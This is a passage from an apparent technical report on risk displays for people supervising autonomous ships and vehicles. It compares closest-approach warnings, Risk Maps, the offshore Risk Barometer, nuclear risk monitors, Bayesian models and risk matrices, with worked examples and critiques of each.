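The thesis's abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of either change, so it is evidence only for the direction of the changes. Even with those figures, a single student project in a simulator would be weak evidence. Testers might also have kept clear of the contours simply because they were lines on a screen, even if the lines had been in the wrong place. Acting earlier is an improvement only if the ship needed help. A study of whether contours improve judgement would have to include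 encounters in which the right decision is to leave the ship alone, as some experiments on supervising collision avoidance do.

### Closest approach at road junctions

On the road, the same calculation has to work within seconds. *Proactive Risk Navigation System for Real-World Urban Intersections* (Puphal, Flade and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver display developed mainly at Honda's European research institute. The software predicts that each car will keep its speed and follow the lanes on a map instead of a straight line. It then finds the time and distance of the closest encounter.

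At a junction, another car may turn left, turn right or go straight on. The software checks all of these paths and uses the one with the highest risk. It defines risk as 1 divided by the time in seconds to the closest encounter, so an encounter three seconds away scores 0.33 and one a second away scores 1. It ignores encounters in which the cars stay further apart than a chosen minimum distance. Using the highest-risk path makes the display cautious, since a car that is about to turn away can still produce a warning.

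The screen marks the predicted meeting point with a red cube and shows a warning sign with the number of seconds left. For bends and crossings, where the danger is driving too fast, a scale compares the car's speed with a target. The target for a bend is the square root of the product of the acceptable sideways acceleration and the bend's radius. For example, an acceptable acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a radius of 8 metres give a target of 4 metres per second.

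Puphal and colleagues ran the system on recordings from three junctions in Offenbach, Germany:

| Situation | What the display showed |
|---|---|
| Crossroads with an oncoming car | Closest encounter in 3 seconds, with the junction 30 metres away; then 1 second, with the junction 15 metres away |
| Sharp right turn | Target of 4 m/s; the scale went from red to yellow as the distance to the turn fell from 40 to 10 metres, and to green at the turn |
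| Crossing with a waiting pedestrian | First warning 90 metres ahead; the target then fell from 12 to 7 to 3 m/s while the driver hardly slowed, and the scale turned red |

The recordings show that the software can process real sensor data and produce sensible warnings. They don't show whether the warnings help, because the team ran the software on the recordings afterwards, so the driver who slowed for the right turn was not responding to the display. Puphal and colleagues name a user study as the next step.

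Such a study might find that the colours confuse drivers. The speed scale turns red when the car is far above or below its target speed, so a driver going much too slowly sees the same colour as one going much too fast. Another bar on the same display colours each junction by its length, from green for short to red for long. A driver could therefore see two red bars with different meanings that call for different responses.

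### Risk Maps

The closest point of approach describes what will happen if nobody changes anything, but a supervisor considering an intervention needs to know what will happen after it. In the ship example, the supervisor might slow the ship down as a precaution. The table gives the results for different speeds of the supervised ship, assuming for simplicity that it changes speed instantly.

| Supervised ship's speed | Closest distance | Time until then |
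|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3.0 nautical miles | 24 minutes |
| 5 knots | 0.89 nautical miles | 26 minutes |
| 7.5 knots | 0 | 24 minutes |
| 10 knots | 0.71 nautical miles | 21 minutes |
| 12 knots | 1.15 nautical miles | 19 minutes |

Slowing by a quarter would cause a collision. Both stopping and speeding up would increase the distance.

In *Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps*, Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2023) developed a driving method called Risk Maps for a driver whose lane is about to end. A Risk Map has future time along one axis and the car's possible speed along the other, whereas both axes of a grid-based map are distances. A red patch at four seconds and 10 metres per second means that a driver who reaches that speed by then is likely to be dangerously close to another car.

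About ten times a second, the software evaluates 21 possible speed curves, once for the current lane and once for a change into the next. All the curves start at the car's present speed. In one, the car keeps that speed. In the others, it accelerates or brakes for a while, at one of ten strengths each, and then holds its new speed. None of the curves includes braking and then accelerating, but the software can arrive at that advice step by step as it recalculates.

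For each curve, the software predicts where every car will be and surrounds each predicted position with a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped spread of possible positions. The spread grows with time. It comes mostly from sensor errors at first, and later mostly from uncertainty about what the drivers will do. The overlap between two cars' distributions gives the probability of a collision.

A low value on this measure several seconds ahead can mean either that the cars will be far apart or that the forecast of their positions is very uncertain. Suppose the forecast has two cars passing 10 metres apart, and they collide if the error in the forecast brings them together within an area of about 10 square metres. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 metres in each direction, the chance of a collision at that moment is about 0.07 per cent. It rises to about 1.2 per cent if the standard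 deviation is 7 metres, but falls to about 0.35 per cent if it is 20 metres, because a very uncertain forecast spreads the other car's possible positions so widely that few of them are near any one point.

The software multiplies the probability of each collision by the damage it would cause. It also includes the chance that the car skids on a bend. It then adds up these products over the future, giving later events less weight because the driver may still avoid them. The published formula is:

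R = ∫ (Σ collision rate × collision damage + skid rate × skid damage) × S ds

The sum covers the other cars, s is the time ahead, and S is the weight, which falls as s increases. Suppose S is 0.8 at two seconds and 0.3 at eight. A collision rate of 1 per cent per second that lasts for one second, with damage of 100 units, adds 0.8 to the total if it is two seconds ahead and 0.3 if it is eight seconds ahead.

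The software recommends the course with the lowest overall score, which may not be the one with the lowest risk. It calculates this score by taking the course's risk and subtracting a utility score, which rewards progress and staying near the driver's preferred speed, and a comfort score, which penalises sharp changes in speed. The designers set the weights behind these scores. For example, a course with a risk of 2 and combined utility and comfort scores of 5 has an overall score of −3, so the software recommends it over a course with a risk of 1 and combined scores of 3, which has an overall score of −2. A driver who assumes the recommended course is the safest one available has misunderstood the advice.

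Puphal and colleagues demonstrated the system live at a transport congress in the Netherlands in 2019. Three test drivers drove the equipped car and two other vehicles at 20 to 40 kilometres per hour along 1.5 kilometres of closed road with two lanes in the same direction. Cones marked the end of one lane. The instrument panel showed the driver of the equipped car a scale with the current and recommended speeds, and strips of lights on the windscreen signalled left, right or straight on. The audience also saw the coloured risk graph on a projector.

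In one run, the gap between the two other cars was large enough for a lane change, and the system recommended changing lane at once while accelerating from 7 to 11 metres per second. In another, the gap was too small. The graph showed one red patch for changing lane while braking or holding speed, and another for changing lane while accelerating. The system recommended staying in lane and braking to 4 metres per second. Once the nearest car had passed, the recommended speed rose to 6 and then 9 metres per second. The driver followed the advice to change lane, but their actual speed stayed at around 5 metres per second.

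The graph could mislead people who rely on it in two ways. Its colours show how likely an accident is in each second, with blue for rates up to 0.5 per cent and red for higher ones, but not how much damage it would do. A gentle bump and a severe crash with the same probability look alike, although the cost calculation treats them differently. The graph in the demonstration also covers only the next six seconds, whereas the calculation covers twelve, so a danger eight seconds ahead could change the recommendation without appearing in the graph meant to explain it.

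The recommended speed fluctuated slightly because of sensor noise. To keep the advice steady, the system changed its recommendation only after a new option had shown a lower risk for at least two seconds. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers about 17 metres in that time. Drivers cannot use advice that changes every moment, but the delay makes the system slower to react when another car does something unexpected. The largest errors came from placing a car in the wrong lane, which smoothing cannot correct.

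Puphal and colleagues report that the method worked the same way on Spanish city streets and German motorway entrances, with other cars and better sensors. These results are evidence that the system runs on real vehicles and produces reasonable advice. The team did not compare drivers with and without the display, so the designers' claims that the graph improves understanding or trust remain unproven.

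### A model of what the driver has missed

The same red patch is useful to a driver who has overlooked a car and a nuisance to one who is already avoiding it. Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning*, extended the method to tell these two drivers apart. Their system represents three errors that a driver can make about another vehicle:

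- In a notice error, the driver is unaware of the vehicle.
- In a forecast error, the driver misjudges its speed.
- In an inference error, the driver expects it to take the wrong path, for example to change lane when it will go straight on.

The software builds two Risk Maps. The first represents the situation as the driver perceives it, so it omits any vehicle the driver has not noticed. The software finds the lowest-cost course on this map and assumes the driver is about to take it. It then calculates the risk of that course on the second map, which includes every vehicle the sensors detect. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the software warns the driver.

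Suppose a motorcyclist wants to overtake a slow car and has not seen another car coming up in the next lane. The perceived map is empty there, so moving over at a constant speed appears safe. On the second map, the same manoeuvre passes through a red patch. A motorcyclist who has seen the car would be expected to accelerate slightly to avoid the patch, and would get no warning.

In simulations, Puphal and colleagues compared this system with a simpler one that assumes everybody keeps a constant speed.

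| Simulated error | How much earlier the warning came |
|---|---|
| Motorcyclist has not noticed a car behind in the next lane | About 2 seconds |
| Motorcyclist overestimates that car's speed | No gain |
| Motorcyclist wrongly expects that car to change lane | About 3 seconds |
| Driver underestimates the speed of a car that ignores priority at a junction | 2.9 seconds |
| Motorcyclist overlooks a car hidden behind another at a junction | 3.6 seconds |

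There was no gain in the case where a motorcyclist waited for the car to pass and then swung abruptly into the lane behind it, because the change of plan was too quick for the model to anticipate.

Part of the improvement may come from the warning thresholds. The new system issued a warning at a risk value of 0.0001, and the simpler one only at 0.001. Puphal and colleagues gave the new system a lower threshold because its risk values are lower when the driver makes no error, so the lower threshold doesn't cause false alarms. But they chose both thresholds using four scenarios with at most three vehicles. With more varied traffic, the new system might need a higher threshold, which would reduce the extra warning time.

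The larger difficulty is knowing what a driver has missed. The simulations gave the software the driver's actual error in every case, but a real car would have to infer it from a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or posture. A driver can look straight at another car without noticing it. If the software wrongly infers that the driver has noticed the other car, it may predict a safe manoeuvre and give no warning, which is worse than having no model of the driver.

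The method would also need to change for a supervisor, who does not choose the next manoeuvre. It would check the autonomous vehicle's own plan and use the model of human error to decide whether the supervisor already knows about the problem. That is harder to infer for someone watching several vessels on several screens than for a driver facing one road.

### Choosing between the three forms

| | Closest point of approach | Risk contour | Risk Maps |
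|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead time | Until the vessels are closest, 21 minutes in the example | Depends on the contour's size; not shown as a time | 12 seconds calculated, 6 shown in the demonstration |
| Assumption about other traffic | Keeps its course and speed | None beyond its present position, unless it has a contour of its own | Keeps its speed along its lane, with growing uncertainty |
| Decision it supports | Whether an encounter needs action, and how soon | Which vessel to look at first | Which speed and lane to choose |

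Differences in time scale limit how well a method transfers from one kind of vehicle to another. In 12 seconds, a car at 40 kilometres per hour covers 133 metres and can stop well within that distance. A ferry at three metres per second covers 36 metres in the same time, and a large ship may hardly have begun to turn. A version of Risk Maps for ships would have to predict minutes ahead. Over that time, uncertainty about what other vessels will do grows so large that the overlap calculation may give falsely low risks.

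The assumption that other traffic will carry on as before is also least reliable in the encounters that matter most. When two ships are on a collision course, the rules require at least one of them to act to avoid a collision. A constant-speed forecast shows what will happen if neither does, so it is useful as a warning but poor at predicting what the ships will do.

The autonomous ship's own plans matter just as much to a supervisor. Suppose the ship in the example is due to turn east in six minutes. Nine minutes after the turn, the two ships will pass 2 nautical miles apart. A display that extends the present course shows 0.71 nautical miles, which may prompt the supervisor to take over even though the planned turn would already prevent the close pass. If the display uses the planned route instead, it shows 2 nautical miles, but this is correct only if the ship does turn. The supervisor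 needs both distances and the time of the planned turn.

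## How does a risk barometer turn many indicators into one reading?

A risk barometer gives a supervisor one reading in place of many indicators. A supervisor can weigh a closing distance against a planned turn for one ferry, but with four ferries there are four sets of distances and turns to follow, as well as each vessel's battery, radio link and sensors.

A Norwegian research centre for the petroleum industry developed the Risk Barometer method for offshore installations. Each installation has a quantitative risk analysis, which estimates how often serious accidents will happen and how many people they will kill. Regulations require companies to repeat the analysis every five years or when the system changes. In the meantime, valves wear out and tests fall behind schedule, but the calculated risk stays the same. In *Safety Barrier Management and Risk Assessment*, Bucelli, Paltrinieri and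 colleagues (2017) describe how the Risk Barometer tracks the risk between analyses and apply it to a production vessel.

### From indicators to a gauge

The method starts from barriers, which are technical, operational or organisational measures that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. On an oil installation, one barrier function is to limit the size of a leak. It has several sub-functions, such as shutting down the flow automatically, and each relies on barrier elements. The elements include a shutdown valve, the electronics that trigger it, a push button, a written procedure and the operator who follows it.

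Staff describe the condition of each element with indicators, such as the number of failed valve tests, the hours of training in the past three months, or the number of outdated procedures. Each indicator gets a score from 1 to 6, and a higher score means a worse condition.

The software then computes a weighted sum of the element's scores. The weights follow Zipf's law, a pattern that the linguist George Zipf described in the frequencies of words. The second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. For three indicators ranked by importance, the weights are therefore in the proportion 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. Dividing each by their total gives 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. Two elements with the same three scores in a different order then get different results:

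scores 5, 2, 2: (0.545 × 5) + (0.273 × 2) + (0.182 × 2) = 3.64

scores 2, 2, 5: (0.545 × 2) + (0.273 × 2) + (0.182 × 5) = 2.55

With equal weights, both would get 3. The ranking of the indicators, which somebody has to choose, makes the whole difference.

The method calculates the status of a sub-function as the plain average of its elements, and the status of a barrier function as the plain average of its sub-functions. Suppose a sub-function has four elements, each scored from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). One is a valve that is stuck open and scores 6, and the other three score 1. The sub-function's status is (6 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. If the barrier function has three other sub-functions, all in perfect condition, its status is about 1.3. That looks nearly perfect, even though the valve will not close and the oil will keep flowing.

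The next step turns this status into a probability that the barrier will fail when somebody needs it. The method assumes that this probability is proportional to the status, so the barrier with the stuck valve is about 1.3 times as likely to fail as one in perfect condition. But if the barrier cannot work without that valve, its real probability of failure is 1.

These probabilities go into a bow-tie model, a diagram with a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and barriers along the lines between them. An accident happens only if every barrier on a line fails, so in a simple bow-tie the failure probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose conditions for a leak arise once in ten years, the barrier that prevents the leak fails 1 per cent of the time, and the barrier that limits its size fails 2 per cent of the time. The model then predicts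 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 large leaks a year. If a large leak kills 0.1 people on average, the expected number of deaths is 0.000002 a year, or two in a million years. The gauge shows a figure like this against traffic-light colours, and a curve beside it shows how the figure has changed.

### The production vessel and its earlier status panel

The vessel in the case study represents a type that works in the Barents Sea, north of Norway. It has 37 barrier functions, and a single function may have several hundred elements. Monitoring all of them would waste effort, so Bucelli and colleagues varied the condition of different barriers in the model to find which ones change the risk most. The most critical barriers were those that prevent a leak or limit its size, and their most critical elements were the emergency shutdown valves.

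Bucelli and colleagues had no real data on the valves, so they simulated 60 months of technical and operational indicators, using trends typical of the industry, and plotted the result as expected deaths per year. The curve stayed between roughly 1.4 and 1.8 deaths per million years. They consider such small changes reasonable because the vessel has thousands of barrier elements, and a few of them should not affect the total much. This may be right, but averaging would flatten the curve even if the valves mattered a great deal. The simulation shows that the calculation works from indicator to gauge, but only data from real installations could show whether the gauge rises before a leak.

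Bucelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet handle redundancy or common-cause failures. Redundancy means one component can do the job if another fails. A common cause, such as ice or a faulty batch of parts, can disable several components at once. The table shows the effect for a barrier with two valves, each with an invented 10 per cent chance of failing to close.

| Arrangement | Chance that the barrier fails |
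|---|---|
| Both valves have to close | 19% |
| Either valve is enough, and they fail independently | 1% |
| Either valve is enough, but a tenth of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both | 1.8% |

The average condition of the valves is the same in all three rows, so the Risk Barometer would give the barrier the same probability of failure each time.

The bow-tie has the same problem, because on this vessel the barrier that prevents a release and the barrier that limits it use the same shutdown valves. In the invented leak example, the two barriers fail together 0.02 per cent of the time if they are independent. If every failure of the first barrier came from a valve it shares with the second, they would fail together 1 per cent of the time, and large leaks would be 50 times as frequent.

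The vessel already had another display, the Barrier Status Panel. It uses fault signals from the vessel's safety and automation system and daily maintenance data to show the status of each barrier function and element, for the main areas and for the whole vessel. It combines elements by simple rules, without accounting for how critical each one is, and its first version covered only technical elements. Bucelli and colleagues point out that the number of degraded elements can fall without risk falling. This would happen if the crew repaired five minor faults on the day a shutdown valve jammed.

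The Risk Barometer is therefore better for comparing how faults affect safety, but the panel is better for noticing that a particular valve has jammed. The two also suit different decisions. *Proactive Approaches of Dynamic Risk Assessment Based on Indicators* (Paltrinieri, Landucci and colleagues, 2016) presents the Risk Barometer as support for short- and medium-term planning, and indicators such as training hours over three months fit that purpose. A manager could use it to decide how many work permits to approve in one area. A ferry's supervisor, who has a minute or two to respond to a sailing boat, would need indicators that change within seconds.

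### Nuclear risk monitors

Nuclear plants have used risk gauges in daily work for decades. Heysham 2 in England was the first nuclear plant with a risk monitor in its control room, according to a case study by the engineering company LRQA. Every US nuclear plant has had a programme for managing maintenance risk since 2000, according to *Application of Colors as Risk Metrics* (2018), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI is an industry research body that also develops a risk monitor called Phoenix.

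Nuclear plants needed a single reading of risk because they do much of their maintenance while the reactor is running. They have backup systems, and the rules limit how long staff may take one out of service. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (1997), noted that even at a plant that complied with the rules, risk could rise sharply for brief periods when several components were out of service at once.

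A risk monitor calculates this rise with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial by the EPRI manager responsible for Phoenix, describes the procedure. When staff record that a pump is out of service, the software marks it as failed in the tree and recalculates the frequency of core damage (significant melting of the nuclear fuel).

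As an invented example, a plant has a normal core damage frequency of 0.00001 a year. It loses its main cooling once in 100 years and has two backup pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump fails to start 1 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent. Losing the main cooling and both pumps therefore contributes 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 to the yearly figure. With one pump out for repair, that contribution rises to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the plant's total rises to 0.000109, nearly 11 times its normal value. Healthy equipment elsewhere in the plant does not offset the missing pump, as it would if the indicators were averaged.

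The monitor then converts the result into a colour. The table gives limits and actions from Weglian's tutorial, and the approvals required at one of seven utilities that EPRI surveyed.

| Colour | Current risk, as a multiple of normal | Added probability of core damage over the outage | What staff do | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 2 | Below 1 in a million | Work as normal | No special approval |
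| Yellow | 2 | 1 in a million | Pay closer attention to risk and take some measures to reduce it | Shift manager |
| Orange | 10 | 5 in a million | Take more measures | Plant manager or operations director |
| Red | 20 | 10 in a million | Never enter it voluntarily; control the risk until it falls or the plant shuts down | Site vice president |

The measures may include briefing operators on important actions, working around the clock until the equipment is back in service, or cancelling other jobs that would raise the risk further.

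The two columns of limits can give different colours for the same situation. Under the limits given as multiples, the invented plant turns orange as soon as the pump goes out of service. Under the limits on added probability, it is green for the first 3.7 days, yellow until about day 18, orange until about day 37, and red after that.

A display that sets its colors by multiples of normal risk can show a more severe color after a plant becomes safer. If an unrelated improvement halves the plant's normal risk to 0.000005, taking the same pump out of service raises the risk to 0.000104, which is slightly lower than before. But this is almost 21 times the new normal value, so the display turns red instead of orange.

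Multiples also draw attention to short peaks. One utility told EPRI that its managers had focused too much on these peaks and left equipment with a small effect on risk out of service for a long time. A day at ten times the normal risk adds as much risk as nine normal days, while two weeks at twice the normal risk add as much as 14. According to Weglian, most US utilities are now moving to limits on cumulative risk. The Phoenix display shows cumulative risk as a tank that fills up, and can show the date and time when the colour will turn yellow.

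A cumulative gauge needs a rule for when to reset to zero, however. If it resets every week, a fault that adds slightly less than the yellow limit each week can last for months without changing the colour. A ferry's supervisor would need both peak and cumulative readings, because a sailing boat on the bow is a short peak in risk, while a faulty backup sensor is a small risk that lasts for the whole shift.

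The same colour can require different responses in different places. One of the surveyed utilities uses green, white, yellow and red, so its yellow corresponds roughly to orange elsewhere. The product page for another monitor, RiskSpectrum's *RiskWatcher*, describes orange as a level that staff cannot enter voluntarily and red as requiring immediate shutdown. At many US plants, however, managers may approve a planned orange period.

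EPRI stresses that yellow and orange are acceptable if staff take suitable measures, but several utilities avoid these colours where they can, sometimes by postponing maintenance until the reactor is shut down for refuelling. The gauge stays green, but worn equipment runs for longer and may fail. Staff also learn little from a colour that never changes. At one plant, planners had to assume severe weather at all times, so the planned colour was yellow even before anybody took equipment out of service, and staff could not tell from it whether the day's work added a little risk or a lot. They also received a colour based on the actual weather.

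EPRI interviewed risk staff at the seven utilities and judged the practice mature and effective. Weglian attributes better equipment and fewer unplanned shutdowns to the maintenance rule and maintenance at full power. Neither source compares plants with and without a risk monitor, so the improvement may come from the maintenance rather than the display. The nuclear record does show that people can work with such a gauge for years, provided each colour comes with a definite action.

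### Live risk models for ships

A fault tree works best when a component has either failed or not. Much of a ship's risk comes from conditions that vary by degree or that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the software has detected every boat. *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* found that Bayesian networks are among the most common tools for assessing risk in the design of autonomous ships.

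A Bayesian network can represent the fact that two faults together are much worse than either alone. Suppose that a ferry's chance of missing a boat depends on visibility and radar in this way, with invented figures:

| | Radar working | Radar failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fog | 0.02 | 0.60 |

On a day with a 10 per cent chance of fog, the chance of missing a boat is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.011 while the radar works. If the radar fails, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105.

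Then a visibility sensor reports fog. The sensor detects 90 per cent of fogs but gives a false report 5 per cent of the time in clear air. The probability of fog and a correct report is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability of clear air and a false report is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The chance of fog is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67 per cent. The chance of missing a boat becomes 0.33 × 0.05 + 0.67 × 0.60, or about 0.42. Two pieces of information have raised the estimate from 1 per cent to 42 per cent.

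Utne and colleagues require a ship's risk model to represent which combinations of causes can lead to a hazardous event, and the ship has to be able to check during the voyage whether those causes are present. The inputs can be broad. *Online risk modeling for autonomous ships with experimental results*, a thesis on a ship that holds its position automatically, uses situation awareness, environmental conditions and loss of power to estimate the risk of collision.

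The controller that Johansen and Utne built in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* can change which machinery is running, which control mode the ship uses, and how fast it goes. It weighs risk against operating cost. In rough weather near rocks, it might start a second generator because a blackout would be dangerous, and in open water it might turn that generator off again to save fuel.

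Other designs put a limit on risk. *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* describes an autonomous underwater vehicle that follows the underside of sea ice and adapts its behaviour to get the most out of its mission while keeping the predicted risk within a limit. A supervisor needs to know which design a vessel has, because a reading above a limit means that something has gone wrong, while a high reading on a vessel that makes trade-offs may mean that the safer option was expensive.

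Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, added an electronic chart to the controller and compared its behaviour with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes. The controller's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's, which is encouraging because a poor risk model could easily have made the ship go too slowly in open water or too fast in a narrow channel. But the comparison tested the ship's decisions, while a supervisor would see the risk value. Many different risk values could lead to the same sensible speed, so the comparison is weak evidence that the values are correct.

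### ReSonAte

In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) checked risk estimates against accidents, but only in simulation. Their software uses the offshore method's bow-tie diagram, with barrier success rates that it measures in simulated runs.

Their main test vehicle was a simulated car that steers by means of a neural network and cameras. The bow-tie has two causes, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the way. The hazardous event is approaching either of them too fast. The neural network is the barrier before this event, because it should slow the car down in time. Automatic emergency braking, which relies on radar, is the barrier after it. The calculation is:

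unsafe approaches per minute = encounters per minute × chance that the network fails to slow down

collisions per minute = unsafe approaches per minute × chance that emergency braking fails

Suppose, using invented figures, that the car meets two obstacles a minute, the network fails 10 per cent of the time and the brakes fail 20 per cent of the time. The collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 per minute. If a camera blurs in heavy rain and the two failure rates rise to 50 and 40 per cent, the collision rate becomes 0.4 per minute. The chance of at least one collision in the next minute is 1 − e^(−collision rate), so it rises from about 4 to 33 per cent.

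While the car drives, separate programs check whether a camera is blurred or blocked and whether the scene differs from the images used to train the network. The bow-tie software uses their output to adjust the success rates. A radar failure sets the success rate of emergency braking to zero, so a severe fault cannot disappear as it does in the Risk Barometer.

To measure the success rates, Hartsell and colleagues ran simulations with only one kind of obstacle and counted how often the barrier failed under each condition. For conditions that are either present or absent, they added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. A barrier that worked in all 50 runs then gets a success rate of 98 per cent rather than 100, which is sensible because 50 runs cannot rule out a rare failure.

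In 608 simulated drives with different weather and various camera faults, the car had an average of 0.83 collisions per minute. Collisions were more frequent where the software had estimated a higher rate. On average, estimates of up to one collision per minute were close to the actual rate, but higher estimates were too high. The changing estimate also fitted the results better than a fixed rate of 0.83, even though that fixed rate was calculated from the results themselves.

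This is better evidence than a curve based on simulated indicators, because the estimates could have turned out wrong. It does not extend to rare accidents, because a car that crashes almost once a minute produces plenty of data, while an autonomous ferry might operate for years without a collision. Hartsell and colleagues recognise this difficulty and propose choosing future simulated scenes so that rare combinations of faults occur more often.

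The calculation also assumes that the barriers share no causes of failure beyond those in the model. The model includes rain, which affects both the cameras and the radar, but a computer fault that stopped both the steering network and the emergency brakes would make collisions more likely than the software predicts. The software gives no range of uncertainty and does not update the severity of a collision as conditions change.

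The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds. The programs that check the cameras and the scene increase the car's processing time per cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds, which would still be fast enough for a display. Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When the efficiency of a thruster dropped to 60 per cent, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, and it fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. They describe this result as preliminary.

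### The case for and against a single number

The main advantage of a single number is that it is quick to read. A supervisor can look at four gauges in a few seconds and see which ferry needs attention, but reading 37 barrier functions for each ferry would take minutes. A single number also puts different kinds of problems on one scale, so the supervisor can compare a weak radio link on one ferry with dense traffic around another, although the comparison is fair only if the same model produced both numbers.

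A number can also show a trend, as long as the model's errors stay about the same over time. Even if nobody believes the exact figure of 1.4 deaths per million years, a rise to 1.8 can prompt somebody to find out what has changed.

Critics can object that a single number doesn't show what is causing the risk. A supervisor might slow a ferry down in dense traffic but hand it to a colleague with a better connection if the radio link is weak, and a gauge at 0.6 doesn't show which problem the ferry has. Changes in the causes can also cancel out. In the earlier example, an element with scores of 5, 2 and 2 had a status of 3.64. If a repair brings the first score down to 4 while the third rises from 2 to 5, the status is still 3.64, so the trend line stays flat even though one problem has become much worse.

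The weights are another weak point. Zipf's law conveniently turns a ranking into numbers, but it describes how often words are used, which is no evidence of how much a missed inspection matters to a valve. This objection applies less to nuclear monitors and Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities according to how the system works. But some of those probabilities come from expert judgement, and Gezer and colleagues still had to choose their severity weights.

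Because a single number hides its causes, designers usually add a drill-down view that shows what produced it. Bucelli and colleagues claim this as a strength of the Risk Barometer. Nuclear monitors have a well-developed version. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a factor that ranks the components out of service by their effect on risk, so that staff know which to restore first. Weglian adds a list of working components whose loss would raise the risk most. In the pump example, the second pump would top that list, because losing it as well would raise the core damage frequency to about 1,000 times its normal value. Staff can then keep other work away from that pump.

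Drill-down helps when the number has already risen and the supervisor has time to investigate. It helps much less with the stuck valve, because if averaging keeps the gauge green, the supervisor has no reason to open the details and see the valve's score of 6.

The top-level reading needs a rule that keeps severe faults visible. When a US reactor is shut down, many plants give each safety function a colour based on how many backups remain, then use the worst colour for the whole plant. This hides no severe faults, but EPRI considers it too cautious in some cases, partly because losing one power supply can count against several functions. On a vessel with thousands of barrier elements, at least one will usually be in poor condition, so a gauge that showed the worst element's condition would rarely be green.

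As a compromise, separate EPRI guidance on combining colours allows one yellow function among several green ones to average out to green, but does not allow an orange or red one to be averaged down. Under this rule, a stuck shutdown valve in the offshore example would turn the barrier red whatever the condition of its other elements. Somebody would still have to decide which elements are critical enough for this treatment, and Bucelli and colleagues' method of varying each barrier in the model is a reasonable way to find them.

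A ferry's supervisor may not have time for even a single click. The software could always show the largest contributor beside the gauge, for example "0.6, radar failed", and update both together. The supervisor could read this almost as quickly as the number alone, but it would leave out a second cause almost as serious as the first.

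## Who decides what counts as green, amber or red?

A supervisor who reads 0.6 on a gauge cannot tell whether to act until someone has decided which colour 0.6 gets. The colour reflects three decisions, usually made by different people. Analysts choose how to measure risk, for example as the chance of a collision in the next ten minutes. The company or a regulator sets the limits of acceptable risk at which the colour changes. An operations manager decides what the supervisor must do at each colour.

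Suppose a ferry's status turns amber as a sailing boat approaches, because the chance of a collision in the next ten minutes has passed 1 in 100,000. If the analysts had measured expected deaths instead, the same encounter might be green with an empty ferry and red with a full one. If the company had set the limit at 1 in 10,000, the status would still be green. If the manager rewrites the procedure so that amber means "stop the ferry" instead of "check the camera", the supervisor has to respond differently to the same colour.

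A colour can indicate either a level of risk or a required action, according to *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, and designers do not agree on which. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* notes that organisations often state the decisions for red and green as clear-cut rules, although the preferred practice is to treat the colours as indicators that help people decide. Treating them as indicators works in a meeting, but a supervisor with a minute to respond needs to know beforehand whether red is an order or advice.

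### Limits for one person and for everybody

Regulators usually express acceptable risk per year, and they use two kinds of limit. An individual risk criterion limits the chance that a particular person dies in a year. A societal risk criterion limits the total harm to everybody, and often sets a lower frequency limit for accidents that kill more people.

A ferry can meet the limit on risk to each passenger and still worry a regulator because it carries many people. Suppose each passenger has a one in a million chance of dying on it each year. That amounts to one expected death every 10,000 years if the ferry has 100 passengers, and one every 100 years if it has 10,000.

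Both kinds of criterion commonly divide risk into three bands. Risk above the upper limit is intolerable, and risk below the lower limit is negligible. In between, the owner may accept the risk only once it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The owner has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost too much for the safety it adds.

To apply the rule, somebody has to put a price on preventing a death. Suppose the price is 8 million dollars and a ship causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. An extra camera that costs 3,000 dollars a year would lower this to 0.0004. The reduction of 0.0006 deaths is worth 4,800 dollars, so the owner should fit the camera. A standby rescue boat for 300,000 dollars a year could remove at most 8,000 dollars' worth of risk, so the owner may decline it.

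Two ships can have the same computed risk, yet one may fail to satisfy the rule because it still lacks a cheap camera. A display that colours ships by computed risk alone cannot show this difference. A supervisor cannot weigh costs and benefits while a sailing boat approaches, so the company has to do this in advance and draw up a short list of actions for amber, such as slowing down or waiting at the berth, which delay the ship by a few minutes.

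### A risk matrix for an autonomous barge

In *A methodology to define risk matrices*, Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues (2022) worked out limits for the risk matrix of a 50-metre crewless cargo barge that sails on inland waterways, mainly in Belgium and the Netherlands. A risk matrix is a table of coloured cells, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Designers would use this one to decide which failures they must design out.

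Bolbot and colleagues began with individual risk. People who work with the barge, such as maintenance and control room staff, benefit from it financially. For them, they used an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and a lower limit of 1 in a million, in line with guidelines from the International Maritime Organization (IMO). For people who face the risk involuntarily, such as kayakers and the crews of other ships, they used stricter Belgian limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

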